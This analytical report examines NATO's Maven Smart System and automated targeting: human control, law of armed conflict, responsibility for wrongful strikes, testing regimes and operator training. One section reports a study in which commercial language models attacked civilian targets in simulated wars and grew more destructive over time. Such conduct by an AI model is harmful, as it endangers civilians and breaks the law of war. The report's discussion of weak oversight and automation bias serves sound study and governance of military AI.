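In May 2026 Palantir staff told Janes how the steps after an operator approves a target could run automatically. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the company's platform can then connect the "firing circuit" from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. In the Link 16 example, the pilot only has to release the missile. Polly Scully, the Palantir defence lead, said that militaries can choose how much to automate and that a human remains in the loop. Some European militaries are apparently further along than others.

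Task Force Maven's officers describe the human role differently. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke told SIGNAL Media that in future land warfare, machines must communicate directly with each other and "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough control to turn around a fight that is going badly. Colonel David, his director, was more cautious in Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*. He compared AI to a "Digital Staff Officer" that presents several already vetted options with their predicted consequences. He said that it "doesn't make the decision" and that a human stays in the loop for lethal engagement.

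The two accounts are compatible if Lubecke means that machines exchange the data and David means that a person approves the shot. But "when they have to" leaves open who decides when that is. If the software decides when to involve officers, they won't see the cases it wrongly treats as routine.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines the usual terms. A human is "in the loop" if a weapon can use force only on a human command, "on the loop" if a person oversees an otherwise automated process, and "off the loop" if nobody is involved. DiNapoli argues that these terms suited simple, linear systems and are no longer useful. The Janes example supports this argument. The pilot is in the loop by definition but may know little more than a set of coordinates, while the analyst who knows that the image is two hours old has no part in the final step.

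Many critics of military AI prefer the term "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. At a minimum, a person should have the evidence to judge a target, the time to do so and the power to refuse. The United States instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three such formulas among Australia's coalition partners. So officers from two nations can each follow their own government's policy and still disagree about whether the same screen gives them enough control.

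Automating the handovers gets coordinates to the aircraft sooner, and nobody has to retype them. But it also removes people who could notice a mistake in the order. Circumstances can also change after approval. If a commander approves a strike at 10:00 and a bus full of passengers stops beside the target at 10:15, the law requires whoever can still stop the attack to reconsider it. An automated link therefore needs approvals that expire, a fresh check before release, and a stop signal that travels as fast as the order to attack.

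Scully's answer that militaries choose how much to automate is adequate for one country's armed forces, but an alliance must also decide whose choice counts. David told Defence iQ that he expects future networks to connect a sensor instantly to the best weapon, "regardless of its platform or nationality". A nation that insists on approving each use of its aircraft cannot let nationality be disregarded. The nation that owns the weapon should set the limit on automation, and the platform should wait for that nation's approval even if the headquarters would rather go faster.

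### One target and three nations

In a hypothetical case, NATO is at war and a satellite belonging to nation A photographs military trucks at a bus depot in an enemy town. MSS NATO links the image to radio signals from the depot. At 10:00 it labels the depot a probable brigade headquarters, with 84% confidence, and recommends an attack by an aircraft from nation B that can arrive in 20 minutes. An officer from nation C commands the operation and holds engagement authority. The collateral damage estimate is three civilian deaths. The joint commander may approve strikes with an estimate of up to five, but B allows its representative at the commander's headquarters to approve no more than one.

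Nation A has the first chance to refuse, through its data restrictions. If it marked the image "not for targeting", the recommendation should never have appeared. It can also decline to take a second image to confirm the first. But if it released the image for any use, it can no longer stop the others from acting on it.

The commander from nation C must check that a brigade headquarters is a type of target the Council has approved, and that both the rules of engagement and the law allow the attack. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law but never looser. The commander can also refuse simply because the strike isn't worthwhile.

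C's legal position affects how the commander interprets the 84%. Additional Protocol I, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, requires an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object is in military use to presume that it is not. All NATO members except the United States and Turkey have joined the treaty. NATO's doctrine includes the presumption, but the United States recorded a reservation. It holds that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. An American commander may therefore decide in good faith that the evidence is sufficient, while an officer from B insists that the depot may not be attacked while any doubt remains.

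Allies may also disagree about whether the depot is a lawful target if buses still run from it. The doctrine says that a site with both military and civilian uses may or may not be a lawful target. Germany called that text legally incorrect because it considers such a site a lawful target by definition. The United States likewise holds that military use costs an object its protected status, so legal differences within NATO do not always divide the United States from Europe. The bus drivers remain civilians in any case, and the commander has to count the expected harm to them.

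Nation B can veto the use of its aircraft even though the commander has approved the target. It can do so through its national approval authority, an official at the headquarters who applies B's laws and national caveats (its restrictions on how its forces may be used). The estimate of three deaths exceeds this official's limit, so the request goes to B's capital. If the platform recommends a cluster bomb and B has joined the treaty that bans them, B must refuse, however low the estimated number of deaths. The pilot must also break off the attack if it becomes apparent that the depot is not a military target.

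If the depot were on an ally's territory that the enemy had occupied, that ally would be a fourth nation involved, because NATO doctrine requires the host nation's consent to targeting on its soil.

Suppose B's capital has not answered by 10:20, and the software finds an aircraft from nation D instead, whose limit is ten. Using it is legitimate, because B's caveat binds only B. But if this happens every time, the ranking will send the most sensitive strikes to the allies with the loosest rules without anyone having decided that it should. NATO could detect this by comparing each nation's share of such strikes with its share of available aircraft.

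The reason for a refusal also matters. If B refuses because the estimate exceeds its limit, the target may still be valid for D, but if B's analysts think the headquarters left yesterday, everyone should stop. When a platform records only "B unavailable", the other nations can't tell which reason applies. B may want to keep its caveats and sources secret, but it could at least choose between "national limit" and "doubt about the target" without revealing much.

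### Whether approving a recommendation meets the legal duties

Under the duty of precaution, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose means that minimise harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether a person can satisfy these duties by approving what software recommends.

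Commanders have always relied on recommendations from their staff, and no treaty requires a general to study satellite images personally. The law compares a commander's decision with what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, so better information should produce better decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) recommend that Denmark use more AI in command because it would speed up information handling and improve decisions, on the condition that commanders know enough about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the reasonable-commander standard.

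There is also a humanitarian case for using software, which can compare every proposed target with the list of protected sites in seconds and flag a clinic that opened next door last week. Supporters expect such systems to reduce human error and civilian harm. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, find these claims hard to reconcile with reports from recent wars, but they accept that properly constrained AI could improve humanitarian outcomes.

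Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these systems do more than assist people. The systems increasingly identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Speed, system errors and cognitive bias can then distort oversight. The case study relies on reports of Israel's use of AI since 7 October 2023, so it cannot show how NATO's headquarters behave. But the mechanism would be the same at Brunssum, where a commander who approves one of five targets recommended from 200 detections would have had no part in rejecting the other 195.

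Critics are right that a click proves very little, because legal responsibility depends on what the person could and did check beforehand. The duty to take feasible precautions also becomes more demanding as tools improve. If MSS NATO can show the age of an image in a second, checking it is feasible, and a commander who skips that check has a weaker defence than one who never had the tool. Saving time makes checks more feasible too, since a headquarters that saves an hour by using AI can use ten minutes of it for verification.

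Proportionality is harder to hand over to software. A program can estimate that three civilians will die, but it can't settle whether three deaths would be excessive. They might not be for a strike on a brigade headquarters, but they surely would be for a strike on an empty truck. Under NATO doctrine, collateral damage estimates are meant to "aid and not replace" the commander's judgement. Even when an estimate is below the approved limit, the commander must still decide whether the harm would be excessive. An application that turns a target green whenever the estimate is under five deaths is therefore misleading, because it presents a limit on authority as a legal conclusion.

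Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, distinguish the direct risk of autonomous weapons from the indirect risk of decision support. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack immediately with no human input, whereas a decision support error causes harm only if people act on it. Decision support can, however, affect several phases of the targeting cycle, not only the mission itself, so it is less clearly the safer of the two than the need for human action suggests. A false label from phase 2 can stay in a target folder for weeks and look more trustworthy each time someone copies it.

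Blanchard and Bruun add that decision support can be hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon in practice. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can turn a person into a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends. If the steps after approval are also automatic, the system behaves much like an autonomous weapon, even though a person still has to approve its recommendations.

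The distinction affects legal reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to examine whether new weapons, means or methods of warfare would be lawful, but it is unclear when this requirement covers decision support. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, the two best-known Israeli systems, could have passed such a review, because the main problems were in how the military used them. They also warn of "intention creep", as when Project Maven moved from video analysis to targeting. A review of its original purpose would not have covered the new use.

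NATO staff build applications so quickly that a tool for tracking supply trucks could become a tool for attacking them within a week. The duty to review falls on the states that joined the treaty. A nation that lends an aircraft would need to know which applications now supply its targets. NATO could notify all contributing nations whenever an application enters the targeting process.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

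Suppose nation B's aircraft attack the bus depot and kill a dozen mechanics, a day after the brigade headquarters left. If everybody checked what they reasonably could, the strike may be a terrible mistake that broke no law. If nobody opened a newer image that showed an empty yard, the strike was probably unlawful.

Nation B is the most likely to be held responsible for the strike. Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, explains that a state is generally responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. It is not responsible if its troops are under another state's exclusive direction and control, but governments almost never give up that much. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), Dutch soldiers in Iraq were under the operational control of a British headquarters. The European Court of Human Rights still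 attributed their conduct to the Netherlands, which had kept full command, its own disciplinary powers and its own rules on the use of force. The veto that lets B stop a strike therefore also makes it harder for B to disown one.

Nation C may also be responsible if its officer acted on its behalf and approving the strike was part of the unlawful act. Courts would judge each state by its own obligations, so the same strike could be unlawful for B but lawful for C.

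Nation A faces a lesser form of responsibility, for aid or assistance, which generally requires that it know the circumstances that make the act unlawful. A would run little risk of being held responsible if it had supplied an image for general use, but more if its officers had confirmed the depot as a target while holding the newer picture.

The alliance's own responsibility is unsettled. Under draft articles by the UN's International Law Commission, an organisation is responsible for the conduct of troops over which it has "effective control". In *Saramati*, a 2007 case about detention by the NATO-led force in Kosovo, the Strasbourg court found that NATO had effective command of operational matters, but attributed the detention to the United Nations because the Security Council had retained "ultimate authority and control". The decision drew wide criticism, including from the Commission.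 Because NATO has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, the mechanics' families could not bring a case against it in Strasbourg.

Individuals can face trial too. Assaad and Dorsey stress that command responsibility persists whatever the technology, so a commander can't pass it to the software. But war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a commander who trusted a wrong label often had neither. Goddard notes that the International Criminal Court can try citizens of its member states wherever they serve. The United States is not a member, so two officers who approved the same strike might answer to different courts.

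Palantir places responsibility with its military customers. When the BBC asked Palantir's Louis Mosley about the US Maven system in the war with Iran, where a strike on a school in Minab had killed many children, he replied, "That's not our role" (Gülen, 2026, *Not our role*). Mosley has a point about the law of war, which puts the duties on states and commanders. The company neither approves targets nor holds engagement authority.

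But a supplier can still cause a wrongful strike. If a hidden software fault moved the depot's coordinates by 300 metres, the commander and the pilot might both have done everything feasible and still hit a block of flats. Any claim against Palantir would depend mainly on its contract with NATO, which is secret, and on national liability law. If the fault were in an application that NATO officers had built, there might be no outside supplier to sue.

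All of this depends on evidence. Under NATO's doctrine, formal records of the decision and the advice behind it are "imperative", especially in phases 2 and 4. David told Defence iQ that MSS NATO keeps an audit trail of where its data came from. Investigators would also need the model's version, the thresholds and ranking in force at 10:00, the screen as the commander saw it, and every nation's approval or refusal. Nations should agree beforehand who may read those records. Otherwise B's prosecutors may be unable to see the newer image, which would show whether their pilot's target was an empty yard, because it is releasable only to A and C.

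## Testing the system before commanders rely on it

Whether a commander is right to trust a label such as "probable brigade headquarters, 84%" depends partly on how often such labels have proved correct. Testers can measure this before anyone relies on the software in a war. NATO has approved MSS NATO twice, once for security and once as a delivered product, but nothing in the public record suggests that either approval required this measurement.

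### Accreditation, acceptance and operational tests

Security accreditors check whether a system can run on a classified network without putting the network at risk. Acceptance testers compare the delivered product with the customer's requirements. In an operational test, typical users do their real work with realistic data and pressure, and testers measure whether the system helps them.

A product can be secure and meet every requirement without being very useful. Suppose a platform must show staff any friendly unit's fuel level within ten seconds. One that shows yesterday's level in three seconds meets that requirement. An operational test would expose the fault when an officer sends fuel trucks to a battalion that refuelled overnight.

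Colonel David said in June 2026 that the security accreditation of MSS NATO gave "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything", according to the SHAPE statement that the NATO Joint Warfare Centre reposted. He meant that the system was permitted to operate, but a busy commander could easily take this as a judgment of its quality.

Acceptance took about a year. According to NCIA's *Annual Report 2025*, the platform passed user acceptance testing with SHAPE's operators in July 2025 and reached interim capability in December. NCIA's letter of confirmation followed on 26 June 2026. Staff had already used the platform in an exercise in May 2025, before the operators accepted it. NCIA planned for "over 1,000 users" at full capability, but David now counts more than 10,000. If the requirements were based on the smaller number, the letter doesn't show that the platform stays fast with ten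 times as many users.

There is much less public evidence of operational testing. NATO planned no formal test at the CWIX interoperability exercise in 2025, but an official told Rozouvan that the alliance looked forward to deeper involvement in the 2026 exercises. Steadfast Deterrence 2026, a nine-day exercise about the Arctic and High North, ended on 13 May. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2026) reports that about 8,000 people took part, all of ACO's headquarters were using MSS NATO, and nearly 550 staff at the centre used it to run the exercise.

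SHAPE's June statement describes the platform as "tested extensively" in this and other exercises. The only specific example comes from Major General Ruprecht von Butler, the centre's commander, who said the tested functions automated the exercise's script and the responses of the opposing forces. Those functions help controllers run an exercise but have little to do with whether a headquarters finds the right vehicles or makes better decisions.

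An exercise tests a system only if the system can fail. For example, NATO could set a maximum error rate beforehand and forbid headquarters to use any function whose error rate exceeds it. In 2025 the NATO Joint Warfare Centre seemed to treat taking part as the achievement when it called the platform's use in Steadfast Duel "a crucial step" towards full operational capability.

NATO does not appear to have published any accuracy figures for MSS NATO. SHAPE's statement, NCIA's annual report and the Joint Warfare Centre's account of Steadfast Deterrence contain none. The alliance may have classified results and good reasons to keep them from Russia, but any nation whose aircraft might be used to act on the platform's output should be able to see them.

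Exercises would be a good place to get such figures, because the controllers know where every simulated tank is. They could compare the headquarters' map with the true positions every hour. Half of the staff could work with MSS NATO and half with the older systems, and the two groups could swap for a second scenario. However, the centre now uses MSS NATO to write the incidents. Reports from the platform will probably fit its data model better than real reports from 32 nations do, so testers should mix in some that are late, contradictory or badly formatted.

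### Turning NATO's principles into requirements

In its 2021 AI strategy, NATO committed itself and its members to six principles of responsible use. The principles are too general to test as written, but testers can turn each one into a requirement with a pass mark. The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from NATO.

| Principle | Commitment | Possible test for MSS NATO |
|---|---|---|
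| **Lawfulness** | Applications comply with national and international law | Testers put 300 protected sites into target proposals, and the application flags every one |
| **Responsibility and accountability** | Humans are clearly responsible | For 100 past recommendations, auditors can name the person who approved each one from the log alone |
| **Explainability and traceability** | People can understand and review applications | Users trace 95 of 100 outputs to the original reports within two minutes each |
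| **Reliability** | Testing covers well-defined uses over the whole life cycle | The detector finds 90% of vehicles in every season, with at most one false alert for each real one |
| **Governability** | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off | An operator disables a faulty function within a minute without losing the map |
| **Bias mitigation** | Developers and users minimise unintended bias | The rate at which the detector mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones differs by at most two percentage points between regions |

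The reliability principle matters most in practice. It ties testing to "explicit, well-defined use cases", so a good test result for finding tanks in satellite images doesn't show that the system can find them in drone video. The principle also applies for as long as the system is in use, so the approvals of June 2026 cannot permanently establish that it is reliable.

NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. Each nation nominates one member. Under its published founding terms, the board writes toolkits and is developing a certification standard. The people in charge of each AI project periodically assess for themselves whether they are following the principles. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, but member nations may ignore everything the board produces. The terms mention no power to inspect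 a system, order a test or stop a deployment, and the board is instructed not to raise "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

NATO's AI certification standard will give commanders only limited assurance. It is a process standard, so a certificate would confirm that a team followed certain steps, such as writing a test plan, but not that the system performed well enough, for example by detecting 90% of the vehicles in a test. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the target date for completing the standard. NATO does not appear to have announced its completion since.

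Such a weak board can be defended, since governments are unlikely to let a committee overrule their own procedures for approving weapons, and a project team knows its system better than outsiders do. But self-assessment lets a team judge its own work, and Task Force Maven has publicly staked its reputation on speed.

Independent testers would help, but NATO is still organising them. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO lists as a goal parts of an alliance-wide testing system that would draw on test centres affiliated with its DIANA programme. It also acknowledges that it needs a better understanding of which testing services and skilled testers exist. Individual countries have similar trouble. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), GAO, the US Congress's auditor, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the Pentagon and concludes that the office overseeing their responsible use has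 problems with collaboration and staffing.

### Testing the parts and the whole

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should debate specific military systems instead of "AI" in general, because a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. One of its examples is MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines image recognition, text processing, automatic alerts and a tool for asking questions in ordinary language. MSS NATO has a similar mix, so measuring its image detection doesn't tell testers how reliable its summaries are.

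Image detection is the easiest function to test because there is a right answer. Testers run the detector on images whose contents they know and count the vehicles it misses and the false alarms it raises. The images should include snow, poor light, camouflage and decoys.

Data matching is the step in which software decides whether two records concern the same battalion. If it wrongly merges two battalions, one vanishes from the map, and if it fails to match two records of the same battalion, the enemy appears to have an extra one. Testers need pairs of records that people have already matched by hand, including hard cases such as a Russian name that three allies spell three ways.

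With text summaries, testers have to check every sentence against the source reports to find invented claims. They also have to read the reports for anything the summary left out, such as the word "unconfirmed". This second check takes much longer, and testers in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

Planning problems have no single right answer, but experienced officers can judge whether a recommended plan would work, preferably without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it. They should also judge plans that human staff wrote for the same problem, because a failure rate of, say, 20% is hard to interpret without knowing how often human staff fail.

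A system can be unreliable even when each of its components works well. If detection, matching, summary and recommendation run in sequence, each is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will be right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Real errors are rarely independent, and staff will catch some of them, so this calculation can't replace testing the whole system.

The US Air Force tried a chain of this kind in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), software from an Air Force laboratory linked three tools from different companies to identify objects, match forces to them and generate plans. One officer said the team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken before. The Air Force was still analysing the data, and its early comments covered speed and the number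 of options but not how errors had passed from one tool to the next.

### A good detector whose alerts are mostly wrong

Suppose NATO searches a region for rocket launchers. The images show 100,000 objects of roughly the right size, including trucks, tractors and sheds, and 100 of them are launchers. The detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 objects. It therefore produces 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

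In general, if p is the share of objects that are launchers, s the share of launchers that the detector finds, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The same detector gives very different results as launchers become rarer:

| Where the detector searches | Launchers | Other objects | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
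| A balanced set of test images | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 99% |
| An area around known bases | 100 | 900 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| The whole region | 100 | 99,900 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

A supplier who tests on the balanced set can honestly report that 99% of alerts are right, but an officer who applies that figure to the whole region will be badly misled. Test reports should therefore state how common the target was in the test images, and testers should use a mix that resembles the area the headquarters will search.

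A detector can still be useful when only 9% of its alerts are correct. This one narrowed 100,000 objects to 1,094 alerts and missed only five launchers. If an analyst needs two minutes to check each alert, 12 analysts can check them all in about three hours. That is fast enough for launchers parked in a barracks, but too slow for launchers that move every 30 minutes. The five missed launchers are a more serious problem, because analysts who check only the alerts will never find them.

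A second sensor can remove most of the false alerts. If a radar with the same error rates examines all 1,094 alerts, it will confirm about 90 launchers and 10 false alerts, so about 90% of the confirmed alerts will be correct. This works only if the two sensors make different mistakes, and a well-made decoy might fool both.

### How many trials a claim needs

If an application overlooks no protected sites in 300 independent trials, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. An application that overlooked 1% of sites would get through 300 trials without a miss about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

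As a rule of thumb, testers who run n trials without an error can claim an error rate below 3/n. A claim of 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free trials, and a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the system made one error in 300 trials, testers could only claim a rate below about 1.6%. To claim 1%, they would need roughly 475 trials in total, with no further errors.

Important command decisions provide far fewer test cases than images do. If a headquarters takes 20 urgent targeting decisions during an exercise and gets them all right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. A nine-day exercise can therefore reveal that urgent targeting is dangerous, but it can hardly show that it is safe. Simulations can supply more trials but are less realistic.

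The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred frames from one video of a parked truck amount to little more than one trial, and images from an Estonian summer don't show how well the system works in January. Testers who want to make the 1% claim separately for summer, winter, night and camouflaged vehicles need 300 clean trials for each, or 1,200 in total. An enemy will also change the conditions on purpose, and more trials won't show how the system handles a trick that the testers didn't think of.

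### Language models in a simulated war

A language model that drafts options for an attack should not propose bombing a hospital. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often three commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1) chose unlawful targets in a simulated air war.

In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five civilian targets, such as a refugee camp, and five "dual-use" targets with both civilian and military functions, such as a railway station. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model. To look for regional bias, he set ten in Eastern Europe, ten in the Middle East and ten in the South China Sea, with the same crisis and unnamed countries in each.

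LLaMA 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. They averaged 3.5, 1.5 and 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation, respectively, and only the difference between the LLaMA and Gemini averages was statistically significant. All three chose dual-use targets far more often, between 15 and 17 times per simulation. Such attacks may be lawful, depending on the circumstances.

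Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA chose civilian targets in little more than 1% of them. Gemini chose none in five out of six simulations, so a tester who ran it once would probably have concluded that it complied with the law.

Region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes, but Gemini and LLaMA both chose dual-use strikes about one and a half times as often in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. With only ten simulations for each model and region, Drinkall could have missed smaller biases.

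The models also became more destructive as the simulations went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on three historical attacks of the same type. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. These values are too rough to predict real casualties, but the trend suggests that testers should use long sessions as well as single questions.

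There are good reasons not to apply the percentages to MSS NATO. Half of the 30 actions were strikes of some kind, which may have pushed the models towards violence, as Drinkall acknowledges. No human officers played the same scenario for comparison. The models acted as governments, whereas a headquarters would use them to advise staff. They were also unmodified commercial versions, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones.

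The differences between the models are more relevant, because MSS NATO supports any model and SHAPE names Meta as one supplier without saying which Meta models NATO uses. Drinkall argues that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. NATO could repeat the experiment with the models it is considering, its own prompts and a few officers as players, which would be cheap by defence standards.

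### The US Air Force's planning trials

The most detailed public figures on machine-made plans come from DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas that began in 2025. Software teams had about two weeks to build each tool, so DASH tested prototypes rather than MSS NATO or US Maven.

In the first trial, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force claimed that the software made them seven times faster without adding mistakes. Comparing the same people with and without the tool is sensible, but the managers may also have improved because they had just practised. Testers can correct for this by having half of the crews use the tool first.

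The second trial, in summer 2025, covered choosing aircraft and weapons for given targets. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI and then built tools for them. The testers compared crews with and without the tools on speed, number of options and quality. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the machines produced solutions in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

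Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took some 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports that the tools could still propose bad or nonsensical options.

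The two accounts are compatible if human plans were often flawed too. But the same error rate creates more work when there are more plans. If 30% of 6,000 solutions are invalid, somebody has to find the 1,800 bad ones, or the headquarters has to ignore most of the output. Finding out whether officers notice subtle errors at that pace requires testing the officers as well as the software.

Canadian and British operators joined the Americans for the third trial, in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best systems' plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The organisers observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs).

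These impressive results make it hard to argue that human planning is always safer. But the Air Force compared its best machines with typical human performance. When seven teams compete, the winner's score is partly luck, so an average for all the tools would be more informative. Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, doesn't say how many plans the percentages cover or who judged them. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers themselves announced effects such as a closed airfield. Claude's example of a subtle error involved weather, so the third trial may have been an easier test of the software in the same area where it had gone wrong before.

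The Air Force has since made the scenarios harder. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round in which the rules of engagement changed during the scenario and a laboratory measured runs with and without the companies' tools in real time. Henley gives no accuracy figures.

NATO could use this design for its air command competition between Palantir, Anduril and Athea, but it would need to add crews who work without any of the three products and count all the plans, not only the winner's.

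### Which changes require a new test

According to the U.S. Department of War, one adjustment to an algorithm in the second DASH trial would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. An equally small change could presumably lower it by as much. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the software and the kind of data that were tested.

NATO does not appear to have published a rule on when MSS NATO needs retesting. A workable one could look like this:

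| Change | Example | Retest before use |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | A new satellite supplier, a nation's new report format, the first snow | Detection and matching, on samples of the new data |
| **Ontology** | A new field for types of drone | Matching, and every application that reads the field |
| **Prompt** | An instruction that tells the language model to be brief | Summaries, especially for missing caveats |
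| **Threshold or ranking** | A display threshold of 60% instead of 80% | Alerts and options, with old and new settings side by side |
| **Model** | A new version of a detector or language model | Every function that uses the model, then the whole chain |
| **Security patch** | A repair to the servers' operating system | A short automatic check, and more if any output changes |
| **Purpose** | A tool for tracking supply trucks starts to propose them as targets | A full operational test, even if the code is the same |

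Prompt changes are the easiest to underestimate, because anyone can reword a prompt and the system still appears to work. For example, a model told to be brief may shorten "two vehicles, possibly tanks" to "two tanks". A change of purpose is just as easy to miss, since the software doesn't have to change. Replacing one company's model with another's is the most demanding change, because the prompts and thresholds usually have to change too.

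Engineers can automate much of the testing by running the same several hundred cases, with known answers, overnight after every change. They shouldn't show the cases to suppliers, who might tune their products to them. If the old version makes 10 errors in 300 cases and the new one makes 14, the difference may well be due to chance, so somebody should read the cases where the answers changed. Engineers also need to add cases regularly, since the enemy will have new vehicles and decoys that the set doesn't contain.

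The rule must be lighter for applications that can do little harm. Officers who can build a tool in three days won't wait three months for permission to use it, and some would hide it. A dashboard of office supplies needs only a short check, but an application that feeds the target list needs the full test, however simple it looks. An urgent security patch may have to be installed before the longer test, which should then follow within a fixed number of days, with the old version ready in case the patch fails.

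### Who pays and who decides

NCIA charges users what its services cost, without making a profit or loss. On that model, ACO would presumably pay for retesting MSS NATO with money from the nations. That would give ACO a reason to call a change minor, particularly if the same budget pays for new functions. NATO could avoid this by setting aside money each year only for testing. If a supplier's update fails a test, the supplier should pay for the second test. A nation that changes its report format shouldn't be charged for the retest, because a charge might lead it to change the format without telling anyone.

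Restrictions on national data limit who can test the system. Realistic tests need real reports, but hardly anyone is allowed to read the reports of all 32 nations. Each nation could run the tests on its own restricted data and send NATO only the number of cases and errors. NATO would have to trust those counts or ask a second nation with access to the data to repeat a sample of the tests.

The 32 nations should agree on maximum error rates once, through the Military Committee, because asking them all to approve every update would be as unworkable as asking them to agree on every setting. They should set these limits before the tests, since it is tempting to move a limit after a disappointing result. Testers outside Task Force Maven would then report on each version, and SACEUR would decide whether the headquarters may use it, so that the task force, which is under pressure to deliver, would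 not be judging its own work. A nation that still found the errors unacceptable could keep its own data and aircraft out of that function while the others went on using it.

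## Training operators and commanders to judge the software

Tests can measure how often MSS NATO is wrong, but the harm its errors do also depends on whether staff notice them. Staff with automation bias trust the software too much. Those with algorithm aversion reject its output even when it is more accurate than the alternative. Training that corrects one bias can cause the other. For example, an officer who has spent a week hearing about software errors may start to dismiss good warnings.

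### What each group must be able to do

Operators have to be able to question the software's output, which is a much bigger skill than finding the right menu and harder to teach. An operator who sees "probable brigade headquarters, 84%" should be able to find the age of the image within a minute, think of another explanation for the radio signals, and know what further evidence would settle the matter.

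Staff who build applications have to test them. A captain who writes a tool for sorting targets will try it on the cases that inspired it. The captain also needs to test it on an undated report and on two units with the same name, and then ask a colleague to try to break it.

Commanders need to know what they have delegated, including the confidence threshold, the ranking rule and what happens when nobody answers in time, but they don't need to know how a neural network works. An instructor can check a commander's understanding by asking which options the platform will never show and comparing the answer with the actual settings.

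Legal advisers have to find the underlying data themselves, because a lawyer who reads only the summary can't tell whether it left out a doubt. An accident in December 2024, when the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter, shows why this is worth teaching. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's staff got their first sign of serious trouble from its legal officer, who noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as an anti-ship missile.

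### NATO's courses and its builders

The course in Stavanger in August 2025 came in two versions, one for general users and one for developers. SHAPE sponsored it and sent an instructor. Palantir's developers and Task Force Maven also helped participants prepare material for the Steadfast Duel exercise, so people practised on work they had to do. In its account of the course, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre described what the software would do for exercises but did not mention practice with wrong outputs or a final test. NATO does not appear to have published the syllabus.

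The task force also offers online training, which Colonel David expects to produce many more applications. He told the AFCEA conference in 2026 that NATO would have "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. But he had already told Defence iQ, before a conference in January, that the task force had created hundreds of builders. Perhaps the earlier figure included everyone who had learned to build, and the later one referred to people who would be producing new software. Only about 50 applications existed by June, so most people in the earlier figure had probably not finished one.

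Suppose 200 active builders each make one change a month, and a proper review of each change takes four hours. The reviews would take 800 hours a month, which is the full working time of five people. In a task force of eight, that would leave three people to connect national systems and support more than 10,000 users.

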